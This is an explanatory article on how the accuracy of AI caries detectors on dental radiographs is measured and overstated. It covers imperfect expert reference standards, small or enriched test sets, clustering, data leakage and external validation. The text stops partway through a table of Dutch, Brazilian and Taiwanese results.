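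The dentist with 425 marks may have been too quick to see decay, or may have been the best of the group at spotting early lesions. Comparing the dentists' marks cannot show which explanation is right. The researchers therefore also tried a majority vote among three experts at a time. Depending on the trio, the vote confirmed 245 to 275 lesions and left another 180 to 306 that only one expert had marked. The researchers did not count these unconfirmed lesions for or against anyone, which is fair when nobody knows the answer but leaves the most doubtful cases out of the score.

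Kunt and colleagues also scored the program and seven other dentists against the dentist who had labelled the training images. The program made fewer errors than six of the seven. The researchers warn that this comparison favours the program, which had learned that dentist's habits, and add that most studies comparing AI with dentists also score against the people who labelled the training images.

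### Why high agreement can still leave many lesions in dispute

Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa ranges from 0.25 to 0.8 among the bitewing studies that Kunt and colleagues cite. *Accuracy in diagnosing caries in young permanent molars using interproximal radiographic imaging* cites a 2018 study in which three experts from different universities reached values from above 0.60 to above 0.86.

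A recent test of the commercial program Diagnocat gives the counts behind a high kappa. Giannakopoulos, Kavadella and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI diagnostic accuracy in approximal dental caries detection on bitewing radiographs*, had two university specialists read 1,540 approximal surfaces separately before they settled their differences. Both called 154 surfaces decayed and 1,324 sound, and they disagreed on the other 62. They therefore agreed on 96 per cent of surfaces. Because most surfaces were sound, two people flagging at random at the same rates would have agreed on 79 per cent. Kappa is the share of the remaining gap that the specialists closed:

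kappa = (0.960 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) = 0.81

By the usual convention, this is "almost perfect" agreement. Yet of the 216 surfaces that at least one specialist called decayed, both called only 154 decayed, or 71 per cent. If one specialist were the reference standard and the other the test, sensitivity would be 80 per cent and specificity 98 per cent. With the roles reversed, they would be 87 and 97 per cent. It would be hard for a program to score much higher against either specialist unless it had learned that person's habits.

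In the study, the program had a sensitivity of 73 per cent and a specificity of 94 per cent against the specialists' agreed diagnosis. Some of the errors counted against it may have been the specialists' mistakes, but the study had no way to identify them.

### What dentists miss on radiographs, and what they see that isn't there

Studies that check dentists' readings against stronger standards indicate that dentists, even together, miss much of the decay, which makes their disagreement matter more. *Radiographic caries detection* (Schwendicke, Tzschoppe and Paris, 2015) reviewed 117 studies of radiographs read without AI, covering 19,108 tooth surfaces. Arzani and colleagues report that the review found a pooled sensitivity of 24 per cent and a specificity of 97 per cent for approximal lesions of any depth in clinical studies. Dentists in those studies missed about three in four of these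 lesions but rarely flagged a sound surface.

Deeper lesions were easier to find. Sensitivity was 36 per cent for approximal lesions that had reached the dentine, and above 60 per cent once a cavity had formed. Most of the studies had a high risk of bias, so these figures are uncertain too.

Cochrane's *Dental imaging methods for the detection of early tooth decay* pooled 77 studies of decay still confined to the enamel. The studies compared dental imaging with histology, drilling or an enhanced visual examination, and the pooled sensitivity was 47 per cent and specificity 88 per cent. In the review's example of 1,000 tooth surfaces, 630 of them with early decay, dentists using the images would miss 337 decayed surfaces and wrongly flag 43 of the 370 sound ones. Sensitivity in individual studies ranged from 0 to 96 per cent. Only 17 of the 77 studies took place in patients. The reviewers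 rated the certainty of the evidence as low and warn that flaws in the studies may make imaging appear more accurate than it is.

Boldt and colleagues tested readers on images designed for evaluating AI. They mounted extracted teeth in wax to imitate a bite and radiographed each arrangement from seven angles, which gave 1,071 images. Ten hospital dentists, ten private practitioners and ten students each read about 36 of them. Measured against histology, the readers had a combined sensitivity of 57 per cent and a specificity of 96 per cent.

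Experience made no significant difference in that study, but lesion depth did. The Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect answers) was 0.81 for the deepest dentine lesions and 0.24 for lesions in the inner half of the enamel. This suggests that the main obstacle was how faint early decay looks on the image, and that more senior labellers would not help much.

The researchers sectioned only the teeth that two dentists had judged to be decayed. They checked the "sound" teeth only with magnifying glasses, a probe and radiographs. This is better than any check in the mouth, where neighbouring teeth hide the sides of a tooth, but it could still miss very early lesions.

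Dentists also see decay where there is none. One cause is the Mach band effect, an illusion in which the eye exaggerates the contrast at a boundary and sees a dark line along the edge of the brighter enamel. Another is a dark triangle that appears on some healthy upper molars. Dioguardi, Guerra and colleagues, in *Radiographic artifacts in the diagnosis of dental caries*, found such triangles on 270 of 1,021 upper molars, or 26 per cent. In their pooled data, the two effects led to a false diagnosis of decay or fracture in about 13 per cent of observations. They found only five studies, with very inconsistent results, and rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low.

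The Mach illusion arises in human vision, so a network need not be subject to it. But if the illusion misled the labellers, the network learns from their labels to flag the same places. The dark triangle is in the image itself, so the program and the dentists can both wrongly mark it as decay. When both do, the study counts the shared error as a true positive.

*Comparison of the accuracy of intraoral scanners, intraoral cameras, radiographs* notes that many studies call radiography the "gold standard" for caries, and that the term may mislead. Bitewings miss too much decay to show how much of it a program finds, even though they may well be the best routine tool for approximal surfaces.

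### Does AI find more decay than radiography alone?

Ammar and Kühnisch compare their pooled AI sensitivity of 87 per cent with a sensitivity of 40 to 50 per cent for ordinary radiography, and conclude that AI can be more accurate than radiography alone. They also compare diagnostic odds ratios, which were 56 for AI and between 2.6 and 17 for dental examination aided by radiographs.

The sensitivities for radiography and AI measure different things. Sensitivity for radiography estimates the share of real lesions that dentists find, and comes mainly from studies that compared dentists' readings with a stronger standard, such as histology or an opened tooth. Sensitivity for AI is the share of the lesions found by dentists that a program also finds. A lesion that no dentist could see therefore lowers the sensitivity for radiography but is not counted in the sensitivity for AI.

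Human readers also score far higher against another dentist's reading than against histology. The two specialists in the study by Giannakopoulos and colleagues would score 80 to 87 per cent against each other, while the thirty readers in the study by Boldt and colleagues scored 57 per cent against histology. The readers and images differed, so the choice of standard does not explain the whole gap. But the specialists' scores against each other are close to the AI's 87 per cent, and such scores are not evidence that a reader, human or AI, finds nearly twice as much decay as radiography allows.

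A fair comparison would give the same images to the program and to dentists and score both against the same independent standard. The AI might still do better, but the pooled figures cannot show whether it would.

### How an imperfect standard changes the score

The effect of a flawed reference standard follows from counting. Let p be the share of surfaces that are decayed, and let SeR and SpR be the true sensitivity and specificity of the readers who supply the labels. The apparent sensitivity of the AI is the share of reader-flagged surfaces that it flags too:

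apparent sensitivity = [p × B1 + (1 − p) × B0] / [p × SeR + (1 − p) × (1 − SpR)]

B1 is the share of decayed surfaces that both the readers and the AI flag, and B0 is the share of sound surfaces that both flag. If the AI and the readers make their errors independently, B1 is the AI's true sensitivity times the readers', SeA × SeR, and B0 is the product of their false-positive rates, (1 − SpA) × (1 − SpR).

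The AI and the reference reader are unlikely to make independent errors when they look at the same image. Faint lesions are hard for both to detect, and misleading shadows can look like decay to both. They therefore flag the same surfaces more often than they would if their errors were independent. This raises B1 and B0, and with them the AI's apparent sensitivity, even though the AI finds no more decay.

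An invented example shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 surfaces are decayed. The readers flag 100 of the decayed surfaces and 40 of the sound ones, so their true sensitivity is 50 per cent and their specificity 95 per cent, close to the figures that Boldt and colleagues measured. An AI that has learned to imitate the readers flags 90 per cent of the surfaces they flag and 5 per cent of the rest, whether or not the surfaces are decayed.

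| | Surfaces | Readers flag | AI flags among these | Readers do not flag | AI flags among these | AI flags in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decayed | 200 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Sound | 800 | 40 | 36 | 760 | 38 | 74 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 126 | 860 | 43 | 169 |

Measured against the readers' diagnoses, the AI has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, because it flagged 126 of the 140 surfaces the readers called decayed. Its true sensitivity is 47.5 per cent, because it flagged only 95 of the 200 surfaces with real decay. Its positive predictive value would be reported as 75 per cent (126 of 169 flags), although only 56 per cent of the flags (95 of 169) mark real decay. The AI is slightly worse than the readers on both true sensitivity and true specificity, but the study's results would not show this.

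Other detectors would score quite differently against the same readers. The next table adds two detectors, one with the same true accuracy as the imitator but independent errors, and one that is always right.

| Detector | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the readers | 47.5% | 90.8% | 90% | 95% |
| Equally accurate, errors independent | 47.5% | 90.8% | 37% | 86% |
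| Never wrong | 100% | 100% | 71% | 88% |

The perfect detector scores lower than the imitator. It flags the 100 lesions that the readers missed, which the study counts as false alarms, and does not flag the 40 sound surfaces that they mistook for decayed ones, which the study counts as misses. An imperfect standard can therefore make a program look better or worse than it is, depending on how far the program shares the readers' errors. A published sensitivity of 87 per cent could come from a program that finds half the decay or from one that finds more than the dentists who labelled the radiographs.

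The imitator is an extreme case, and real networks may be more accurate than the labels they were trained on. Dentists who miss a visible lesion because they are tired or in a hurry will mark similar lesions on other images, so a network trained on thousands of examples can learn to recognise such lesions without repeating the occasional misses. The HUNT4 results fit this explanation, since the best network came closer to the consensus than the individual clinicians did. But training cannot remove an error that the labellers make consistently, such as always reading a certain shadow as decay.

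Researchers can in principle estimate the AI's true accuracy from its apparent accuracy if they know the readers' true sensitivity and specificity and how strongly the AI's errors correlate with the readers' errors. Measuring that correlation requires a better reference standard than the readers' diagnoses for at least some of the images.

### The case for expert labels

Expert reading is a defensible standard. Giannakopoulos and colleagues call expert consensus practical and common in imaging research, though "not infallible", and list the lack of histology among their study's limitations. Dentists also decide whether to treat a tooth without histology, using a radiograph, an examination and what they know about the patient. A program that helps an inexperienced dentist read a bitewing as two specialists would is useful, even if all of them miss the same hidden lesions.

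Stronger standards also have drawbacks. Studies of extracted teeth in wax don't reproduce the conditions of imaging patients, who move, have fillings and bite at awkward angles. Kunt and colleagues cite evidence that laboratory studies may overestimate the sensitivity of radiographs and underestimate their specificity. Researchers using histology may also set the threshold for decay at the slightest loss of mineral, and a dentist might only monitor such a lesion.

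This defence supports only a modest claim, because agreement with experts is good evidence that a program reads radiographs much as they do. To make the more usual claim that it finds 87 per cent of decay, or decay that dentists cannot find, researchers need a standard that does not depend on the same reading. The defence also requires the experts' consensus to resemble routine clinical diagnosis. Giannakopoulos and colleagues withheld clinical information from their specialists, as many AI studies do, whereas a dentist in practice would have examined the tooth.

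Few studies score AI caries detectors against histology or micro-CT. Garcia Cañas and colleagues opened teeth to confirm dentine lesions, but this check is only partial because it leaves out surfaces that look sound. Cochrane suggests cone-beam CT as a possible reference standard for studies of this kind. Its radiation dose is too high for routine caries scans, but researchers could use scans that dentists had taken for another purpose.

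The usual objection to histology, that networks need too many images, applies much less to testing than to training. Developers could train a program on thousands of radiographs labelled by dentists, then test it on a few hundred with a verified diagnosis. Boldt and colleagues made their image set for testing, so that buyers could compare commercial programs with one another and with the thirty human readers. The set is smaller than its 1,071 images suggest, because the natural decay comes from 53 teeth, each radiographed seven times.

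## Are the test datasets large and representative enough?

Most studies of AI caries detectors use far more teeth than the 53 in Boldt and colleagues' image set, but their dataset sizes can mislead too. Ammar and Kühnisch found between 112 and 3,686 radiographs per dataset in their 14 bitewing studies. *From remote screening to precision prevention* describes a later review of 23 bitewing studies, with a range of 112 to 8,539. Researchers used most of those images for training and measured accuracy only on the ones they kept for testing, usually a few hundred at most, which is enough for a rough overall score. The choice of images is a more serious problem, because researchers often leave out the difficult ones and include more decay than a dentist would probably see in ordinary patients.

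### How many cases are behind each score

The table covers the five studies that Ammar and Kühnisch pooled. The percentages follow from the counts that they print.

| Study | Radiographs in dataset | Radiographs in test | Decayed cases | Sound cases | Share decayed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayraktar and Ayan | 1,000 | 200 | 375 | 2,325 | 14% | 72% | 98% |
| Chen and colleagues | 978 | 160 | 536 | 1,551 | 26% | 72% | 93% |
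| Estai and colleagues | 2,468 | No separate test set | 329 | 350 | 48% | 89% | 86% |
| Panyarak and colleagues | 2,758 | 196 | 126 | 54 | 70% | 91% | 63% |
| Suttapak and colleagues | 2,250 | 450 | 360 | 90 | 80% | 96% | 82% |

Estai and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation instead of a separate test set. Their counts add up to 679, and Panyarak and colleagues' counts add up to 180. Neither total matches the number of radiographs in its study, so it is unclear what each team counted as one case.

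Sensitivity depends only on the decayed cases and specificity only on the sound ones, so a test dataset can be large enough to measure one precisely but not the other. Panyarak and colleagues' network correctly classified 34 of 54 sound cases, a specificity of 63 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 50 to 75 per cent by Wilson's method. For Bayraktar and Ayan's 2,325 sound surfaces, the same method gives an interval of 97.6 to 98.7 per cent.

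About 200 independent decayed cases are enough to measure a sensitivity near 85 per cent to within five percentage points. Four of the five studies had more, though not all of their cases were independent. Some other tests are much smaller. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early dental caries detection in bitewing radiographs*, trained a network on 304 radiographs and tested it on 50.

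A test set is more likely to be too small when researchers divide its lesions by depth. *Detection of Proximal Caries Lesions on Bitewing Radiographs Using Deep Learning Method* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) graded the 536 lesions in its test set in five stages. The network found 73 of the 80 deepest lesions, but only 18 of the 63 in the outer half of the enamel, or 29 per cent (confidence interval 19 to 41 per cent). The network was poor at finding these earliest lesions, but the test included too few of them to measure its detection rate precisely.

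The same table in Chen and colleagues' paper explains the doubtful figures by lesion depth in Ammar and Kühnisch's review. The reviewers appear to have entered the network's false alarms at each depth as missed lesions. Chen and colleagues' counts give a sensitivity of 79 per cent for dentine lesions and 65 per cent for enamel lesions, while the reviewers' counts give 84 and 69 per cent.

A small test set can also inflate reported accuracy when researchers try several networks on it and report the best. Ammar and Kühnisch warn that most of the studies they reviewed developed multiple algorithms on a fairly small dataset, which may have inflated the results. With 375 decayed surfaces, a measured sensitivity of 72 per cent has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points from chance. If ten equally good networks made independent errors, the highest-scoring one would score about 3.5 points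 too high on average. Networks tested on the same images share many errors, so the real inflation is probably smaller.

Some totals also include altered copies of the same radiographs. Developers often enlarge a training set by adding flipped, rotated, blurred or brightened versions, which is called augmentation. This can make a network more robust, but it adds no new patients. *Deep Learning-Based Dental Caries Diagnosis*, a review of 17 studies of radiographs and photographs, gives a total of 41,384 tooth images after augmentation, so the number of original images must be lower.

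### Why 2,325 surfaces can count as 560

The interval for Bayraktar and Ayan's specificity is too narrow because it treats 2,325 surfaces on 200 radiographs as independent. Teeth in one mouth tend to be alike, but each also has its own characteristics, as *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* points out. The sample is therefore equivalent to somewhere between 200 and 2,325 independent cases.

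Statisticians estimate where it lies with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of cases in a cluster, such as the surfaces on one radiograph. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how alike the cases in a cluster are, from 0 if they are no more alike than cases from different clusters to 1 if they are all the same. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would carry the same information. *Resin Infiltration of Non-Cavitated Proximal Caries Lesions in Primary and Permanent Teeth*, a review of a treatment for early decay, reduces its trials' sample sizes in this way before combining their results.

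Bayraktar and Ayan's test set has 2,325 sound surfaces on 200 radiographs, an average of 11.6 per radiograph. The next table shows how the uncertainty in the 98.2 per cent specificity estimate changes under three assumed values of the ICC.

| Assumed ICC | Design effect | Effective number of sound surfaces | 95% confidence interval for specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,325 | 97.6–98.7% |
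| 0.1 | 2.1 | about 1,130 | 97.2–98.8% |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | about 560 | 96.7–99.0% |

The interval widens with the square root of the design effect, so its width roughly doubles at an ICC of 0.3. This changes little in this study, because the specificity is still at least 96.7 per cent, but the same correction matters more for a test with few sound cases. Clustering also matters less for sensitivity here, because each radiograph has only about two decayed surfaces on average. In every case, the correction widens the interval without changing the estimate, so a study that ignores clustering overstates the precision of its estimate, but not necessarily the program's accuracy.

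The assumed values are within the range that researchers have measured for decay. Masood, Masood and Newton (2015), in *The clustering effects of surfaces within the tooth and teeth within individuals*, found ICCs of 0.21 for teeth and 0.30 for surfaces in a survey of British adults. Their design effect for all the surfaces in a person's mouth was 38, which implies about 124 surfaces per person. A bitewing shows far fewer surfaces, so its design effect is much smaller. *Cluster Effects in a National Dental PBRN restorative study*, based on a network of dental practices, reports lower ICCs of 0.03 to 0.15 for outcomes such as decayed surfaces within a patient.

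These ICCs measure how decay clusters, but the precision of a specificity estimate depends on how false alarms cluster. The ICC for false alarms could be higher if, for example, one badly exposed radiograph sets off five of them, or close to zero if they occur almost at random. Readers can't calculate it from the printed 2 × 2 tables, which don't show which surfaces came from the same image. Some radiographs may also come from the same patient, which would make the clusters larger than a single image.

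Chen and colleagues accounted for clustering when they planned the size of their test set. They expected an accuracy of 85 per cent for the network and 75 per cent for dental postgraduates, and calculated that they needed 534 independent surfaces to detect the difference. With 11 surfaces per bitewing and an assumed ICC of 0.2, the design effect was 3, so they needed 1,602 surfaces, or 146 bitewings, and they used 160 bitewings. But they compared the network with the postgraduates using McNemar's test, which in its usual form treats every surface as independent.

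Chaple Gil and colleagues were stricter and left the usual confidence intervals out of their main figure, because most studies lacked the patient-level data needed to correct them for clustering. Uncorrected clustering was also one of the main reasons they rated the studies' analyses poorly. Arzani and colleagues' total of 29,423 diagnostic tests from 20 studies overstates the evidence in another way. They list up to four networks from one study and appear to have entered each separately, which counts the same test images several times.

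### What researchers leave out

A larger test set reduces random error but does not correct biased selection. Chen and colleagues included a bitewing only if it had at least one approximal lesion. They discarded images with severe noise, haziness, distortion or shadows, and did not count surfaces with fillings or crowns. *Evaluation of Caries Detection on Bitewing Radiographs* (Ayhan, Ayan and colleagues, 2025) excluded third molars, restored surfaces and images with technical or positioning errors that could hinder diagnosis.

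A score from clean images of unfilled surfaces does not apply to the many mediocre images and filled teeth that dentists have to read. There are still reasons to exclude filled teeth and unreadable images from a test. Ayhan and colleagues could not tell from a radiograph whether decay under a filling was new or had been there when the dentist placed the filling, and a dentist would retake an unreadable image instead of diagnosing from it.

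Researchers may also exclude images because the diagnosis is uncertain. This is sensible in training, since a network can hardly learn from unreliable labels, but in testing it removes the cases on which dentists would most like a second opinion.

All this can produce spectrum bias, a distortion that arises when the test cases are easier or harder than those a dentist would meet in practice. Chen and colleagues' counts show how large it can be. Only 12 per cent of their lesions were in the outer half of the enamel. If such lesions made up half the total and the same network found the same share at each depth, its sensitivity would fall from 72 to 53 per cent. Without any such lesions, it would have been 78 per cent.

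Selection can also make a program look less accurate. Every sound surface in Chen and colleagues' test came from an image that also showed decay. Such surfaces may be harder to recognize as sound than those in a healthy mouth, because they are more likely to have slight mineral loss. The network might therefore raise fewer false alarms in patients without decay. Excluding poor images very probably makes a program look more accurate, but the combined effect of all the selection on sensitivity and specificity is hard to predict.

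Adding decayed cases to a test set, which researchers call enrichment, raises the share of surfaces with decay. In Ayhan and colleagues' test set, 891 of 2,160 surfaces were decayed, or 41 per cent. The training set had 8,096 lesions on 29,380 surfaces, or about 28 per cent. Bayraktar and Ayan, who also worked on that study, had earlier drawn radiographs at random from a database and found decay on 16 per cent of the training surfaces and 14 per cent of the test surfaces. Enrichment is an efficient way to get enough lesions to measure sensitivity, but it can mislead readers who take the predictive values as a forecast for their own patients.

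Across the five pooled studies, sensitivity rises with the share of decayed cases, from 72 per cent in the two studies with the least decay to 96 per cent in the one with the most. Specificity mostly falls. This may be because a network trained on many decayed examples flags decay more readily. The unit of analysis may also contribute, because counting by image can raise sensitivity. Five studies are too few to separate these explanations, but they suggest that the pooled sensitivity of 87 per cent depends partly on how researchers assembled their test sets.

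### How often a flag is right where decay is rarer

Arzani and colleagues found a pooled positive likelihood ratio of 10.4. At the 27.3 per cent prevalence in their data, this means that 79 per cent of flags are correct. The table repeats the calculation for lower prevalences. Its last column uses a ratio of 8.5, calculated from their pooled sensitivity of 85 per cent and specificity of 90 per cent. The two ratios differ because they pooled the likelihood ratio separately.

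| Share of cases decayed | Chance that a flag is right, ratio 10.4 | Chance that a flag is right, ratio 8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 79% | 76% |
| 10% | 54% | 49% |
| 5% | 35% | 31% |

At 5 per cent prevalence, 50 of every 1,000 surfaces are decayed and 950 are sound, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong flags than right ones. A program with a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent would correctly flag about 42 of the decayed surfaces and wrongly flag 95 of the sound ones.

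On their enriched test set, 65 per cent of the flags from Ayhan and colleagues' network were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, this share would fall to about 30 per cent on Bayraktar and Ayan's test set, where 14 per cent of surfaces were decayed. The share falls much less for a program with very few false alarms. Bayraktar and Ayan's program, which has a likelihood ratio of 40, would still be correct in about 68 per cent of its flags at a prevalence of 5 per cent.

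These calculations assume that the likelihood ratio stays the same as prevalence changes. It may not, because groups with less decay often have a different mix of early and deep lesions. A clinic would therefore need to test the AI on its own patients' radiographs to know how often its flags are correct.

Arzani and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that the 27.3 per cent in their data is noticeably lower than the prevalence of caries in the community, and infer that the image sets have selection bias. But community prevalence is normally the share of people with any decay, while their 27.3 per cent is a share of surfaces, teeth and images. One decayed surface makes a person a case, so the share of people is always at least as high as the share of surfaces, and usually much higher. In Ayhan and colleagues' test set, 41 per cent of surfaces were decayed, but 96 per cent of images showed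 decay. In Chen and colleagues' set, the figures were 26 and 100 per cent.

A fair comparison would need a community survey that counts the same units, and that survey would probably find decay on far fewer than 27 per cent of surfaces. *Dental Caries Detection in Children Using Intraoral Scanners Featuring Fluorescence* studied 219 five-year-olds and had to adapt its statistics because so many surfaces were healthy. Arzani and colleagues are right to suspect selection bias, but at least in the studies that counted surfaces, the likelier bias is towards too much decay.

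### Children, filled teeth and other gaps

Of the 14 studies Ammar and Kühnisch reviewed, 11 used bitewings of permanent teeth and three did not specify the type of teeth. None aimed to build a detector for children's primary teeth. Primary teeth differ from permanent teeth in shape and in how they look on a radiograph, so a good score on permanent teeth is weak evidence that a detector will work on primary teeth.

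Newer work has begun to fill this gap. For *Evaluation of a YOLOv5x Based Deep Learning Model for Interproximal Caries Segmentation*, researchers labelled 1,000 bitewings of primary teeth and 1,000 of permanent teeth, with 5,704 lesions in all. They kept a tenth of the images for testing. On the primary teeth, the network had 78 per cent recall (sensitivity) and 80 per cent precision. This suggests such detectors can work in children, although the margin of error is wide because the test used only about 100 radiographs of primary teeth.

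Some test datasets also cover adults with many fillings poorly. Chen and colleagues and Ayhan and colleagues both excluded restored surfaces, so their scores cover only part of these patients' mouths. The scores don't measure how well the AI detects decay at the edge of a filling, a common reason for replacing one.

Other gaps are hard to measure because researchers give only brief descriptions of their patients. *Artificial Intelligence Methods in the Detection of Oral Diseases on Pantomographic Images*, a review of panoramic studies, lists the patients' sex as "not specified" for a set of 8,138 images from Cyprus and another of 6,028 from a children's hospital in Beijing. *From remote screening to precision prevention* cites work that found ethnic minorities under-represented in data for AI in oral and craniofacial health. Skin colour does not appear on a dental radiograph, so any effect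 of ethnicity on a caries detector would be indirect, for example through different amounts of untreated decay or older X-ray equipment. Researchers can't check for such an effect without a description of the patients.

Ammar and Kühnisch recommend that researchers share anonymized images in open repositories so that others can test programs on them. A few such sets now exist. *Student Performance in Bitewing Caries Detection* used a public set of 100 bitewings from four different X-ray units, with about 2,000 surfaces. The set's compilers accepted teeth with fillings and did not select for decay, but they included only permanent teeth and left out images with extensive artefacts or large overlaps between teeth. *From remote screening to precision prevention* also mentions a labelled set of photographs from an underserved region, but it came from a single device and has little information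 about the patients. Researchers can use a shared set to compare programs on the same images, but it is no longer a fair test once developers train on it.

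## Does the accuracy hold on radiographs from other clinics?

Most published accuracy figures for AI caries detectors come from internal tests, which use radiographs from the same source as the training data. These tests cannot show how well a program will work on radiographs from elsewhere, and direct tests of that have given mixed results. In *Generalizability of deep learning models for dental image analysis*, Krois, Garcia Cantu and colleagues (2021) tested a network from Berlin, built to detect another dental disease, on radiographs from Lucknow, India. Its sensitivity fell by more than half. In *Artificial Intelligence to Assess Dental Findings from Panoramic Radiographs*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a caries detector from the Netherlands on radiographs from Brazil and Taiwan. It separated decayed teeth from sound ones almost as well as it had on Dutch radiographs, but its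 false alarm rate in Brazil was nearly twice the Dutch rate.

### How an internal test flatters a program

Even an internal test is fair only if the test images are new to the program. If information about them reaches the program during training, this is called data leakage. Researchers can cause it without noticing, most easily by dividing the data by image instead of by patient. Suppose every patient has four bitewings and a researcher puts a random fifth of all images into the test set. For any test image, the chance that the patient's other three bitewings are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. For the other 99 per cent or so of test images, the program has trained on at least one radiograph of the same mouth. Neighbouring bitewings may even show the same tooth surface from slightly different angles, so the program can detect a lesion correctly by matching it to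 one it saw in training.

The remedy is to keep all of a patient's images together, in either the training set or the test set. In *Development and Validation of AI System for Tooth Detection and Diagnosis*, Van Nistelrooij, Jurkáček and colleagues (2026) set aside 242 of their 2,094 patients for testing, with 400 of the 3,705 radiographs. In *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues (2026) want reviewers to check every study for this separation.

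Altered copies of radiographs can leak in the same way. If developers flip, rotate or brighten their images before splitting them into training and test sets, versions of the same radiograph end up in both. If each radiograph has five versions and a random fifth of all the images is used for testing, about 998 in 1,000 test images would have a near-duplicate in the training set. Developers avoid this by splitting the original images first and altering only the training images.

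A test set also stops being new once the developer uses its results to choose the network, the cut-off or when to stop training, because each choice partly fits chance features of those images. Wang and colleagues avoided this by choosing their cut-off on a separate set of Dutch images.

Sharing patients or copies of images between the training and test sets, or tuning on the test set, makes a score too high even for the clinic that supplied the images. A network can also learn cues that work only at that clinic. Wang and colleagues noticed that their Dutch radiographs carried text labels, the Brazilian ones had strong contrast and the Taiwanese ones were brighter. If a clinic used one machine mostly for patients with bad teeth, a network could learn to flag more decay whenever that machine's label appeared. This would also work on held-out images from the same clinic, so a clean split would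 not expose the problem, but it would fail at a clinic without the label.

Leakage is hardest to rule out for general-purpose multimodal models, such as those used in chatbots that accept images. Researchers can test such a model on radiographs without first training it on dental images, so there may be no training split to inspect. Kachmar and colleagues point out that investigators may have no access to the company's training data, which could include public dental radiographs. The company can also change an online model between two tests. Kachmar and colleagues therefore recommend recording the exact model and date, the prompts and settings, the results of repeat runs, and the rule for converting a written answer into a yes or no.

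### What is new in each kind of test

"New images" can mean several things, and each kind of test removes different advantages.

| Source of the test images | What is new to the program | What may stay the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of one collection | The images, and the patients if the split is by patient | Clinic, machines, period, labellers | Bayraktar and Ayan |
| Later period at the same clinics | Images, period, most patients | Clinics, machines, labellers | Dutch test by Wang and colleagues |
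| Another site | Patients, local dental care, usually machines | Labellers, rules for excluding images | Lucknow test by Krois and colleagues |
| Another maker's sensor | Hardware and image processing | Clinic, type of patient, labellers | A clinic that replaces its sensors |

A study that uses radiographs from several clinics doesn't necessarily test its program at a new one. Van Nistelrooij and colleagues collected radiographs from a clinic in Slovakia and another in Egypt, but both clinics supplied training and test images. On the held-out patients, the program found 72 per cent of the teeth that a panel of clinicians had called decayed, with a specificity of 97 per cent and an F1 of 0.71. For root-canal treatments, which are much easier to see, F1 was 0.98. One program can evidently work at two different clinics after training on images from both, but its accuracy at a third is still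 unknown.

External tests of caries detectors are rare. Chaple Gil and colleagues found them in only five of the 28 studies they reviewed, which covered photographs and three-dimensional scans as well as radiographs. Only one of the twelve studies with exact counts was external, so the review's sensitivities of 36 to 94 per cent almost entirely reflect performance on images from familiar sources. *Explainability, Bias and Generalizability of AI Models in Dentistry*, a 2026 review, included only 11 studies, all retrospective.

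In a review cited by Kachmar and colleagues, 70 of 86 radiology algorithms did at least slightly worse on outside data. It is therefore reasonable to expect a program that hasn't been tested externally to lose some accuracy at other clinics, though it may still work well there.

### From Berlin to Lucknow

Krois and colleagues knew of no earlier study of this question in dentistry when they published their experiment in 2021. Their network outlined apical lesions, which are areas of damage around the tip of a root, rather than caries. The researchers had 650 panoramic radiographs from the Charité hospital in Berlin and 650 from King George's Medical University in Lucknow. From each set they reserved 150 for testing, 100 of which showed lesions. Four specialists marked every image from both cities, and a more experienced dentist reviewed their marks.

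After training on 500 images from Berlin, the network had a pixel-level sensitivity of 48 per cent on images from Berlin and 22 per cent on images from Lucknow. Its positive predictive value was almost the same for both (64 and 63 per cent). The network missed far more of the diseased area in the Lucknow images, but the areas it marked were about as likely to be diseased.

The researchers then replaced the Berlin training images with Lucknow ones in steps, keeping the total at 500. The F1 scores at the two extremes were:

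| Training images | F1 on Berlin test | F1 on Lucknow test |
|---|---|---|
| All from Berlin | 54.1% | 32.7% |
| All from Lucknow | 50.9% | 46.1% |

The top row, the usual comparison, shows that the network trained in Berlin scored 21 percentage points lower in Lucknow than in Berlin. The right-hand column is more informative because it compares two networks on the same test. Training in Lucknow instead of Berlin added 13 points there. Local training did not recover the other 8 points, most likely because the Lucknow images were harder. The network trained entirely in Lucknow also scored higher in Berlin than in Lucknow. A lower score at an outside clinic therefore doesn't only reflect poor transfer, and a program can transfer badly without a visible drop if the new images are easier.

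Krois and colleagues also looked for the cause of the poor transfer. The Lucknow radiographs were brighter and had more contrast, so the researchers adjusted the Berlin training images to match. This did not help, and it slightly lowered sensitivity in both cities.

Differences between the patients seem to have mattered more. In the training sets, 78 per cent of the Berlin images showed a root-canal filling, against 28 per cent of the Lucknow images. The Berlin-trained network's sensitivity on Lucknow images was 32 per cent for those with root-canal fillings and other restorations, and 17 per cent for those without any. Each group had only 30 images, but the difference suggests that the network had learned to use dental work as a cue for disease, and that cue is often missing in Lucknow.

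A caries detector could similarly learn to treat fillings as a sign of decay, since people with many fillings have had a lot of decay. But this experiment tested a different disease with a network trained on 500 images, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a current caries detector would lose.

### From the Netherlands to Brazil and Taiwan

Wang and colleagues directly tested caries detection, as one of eight findings on panoramic radiographs. They trained their program on 4,044 Dutch images from several clinics and machines. They then tested it on 1,201 later Dutch images, 1,173 from Brazil and 251 from a hospital in Taiwan. They counted each tooth as one case. The false alarms per radiograph in the last row are calculated from the published specificities and counts.

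| Caries result | Netherlands, later images | Brazil | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teeth with decay | 3.4% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| AUC | 0.825 | 0.798 | 0.823 |
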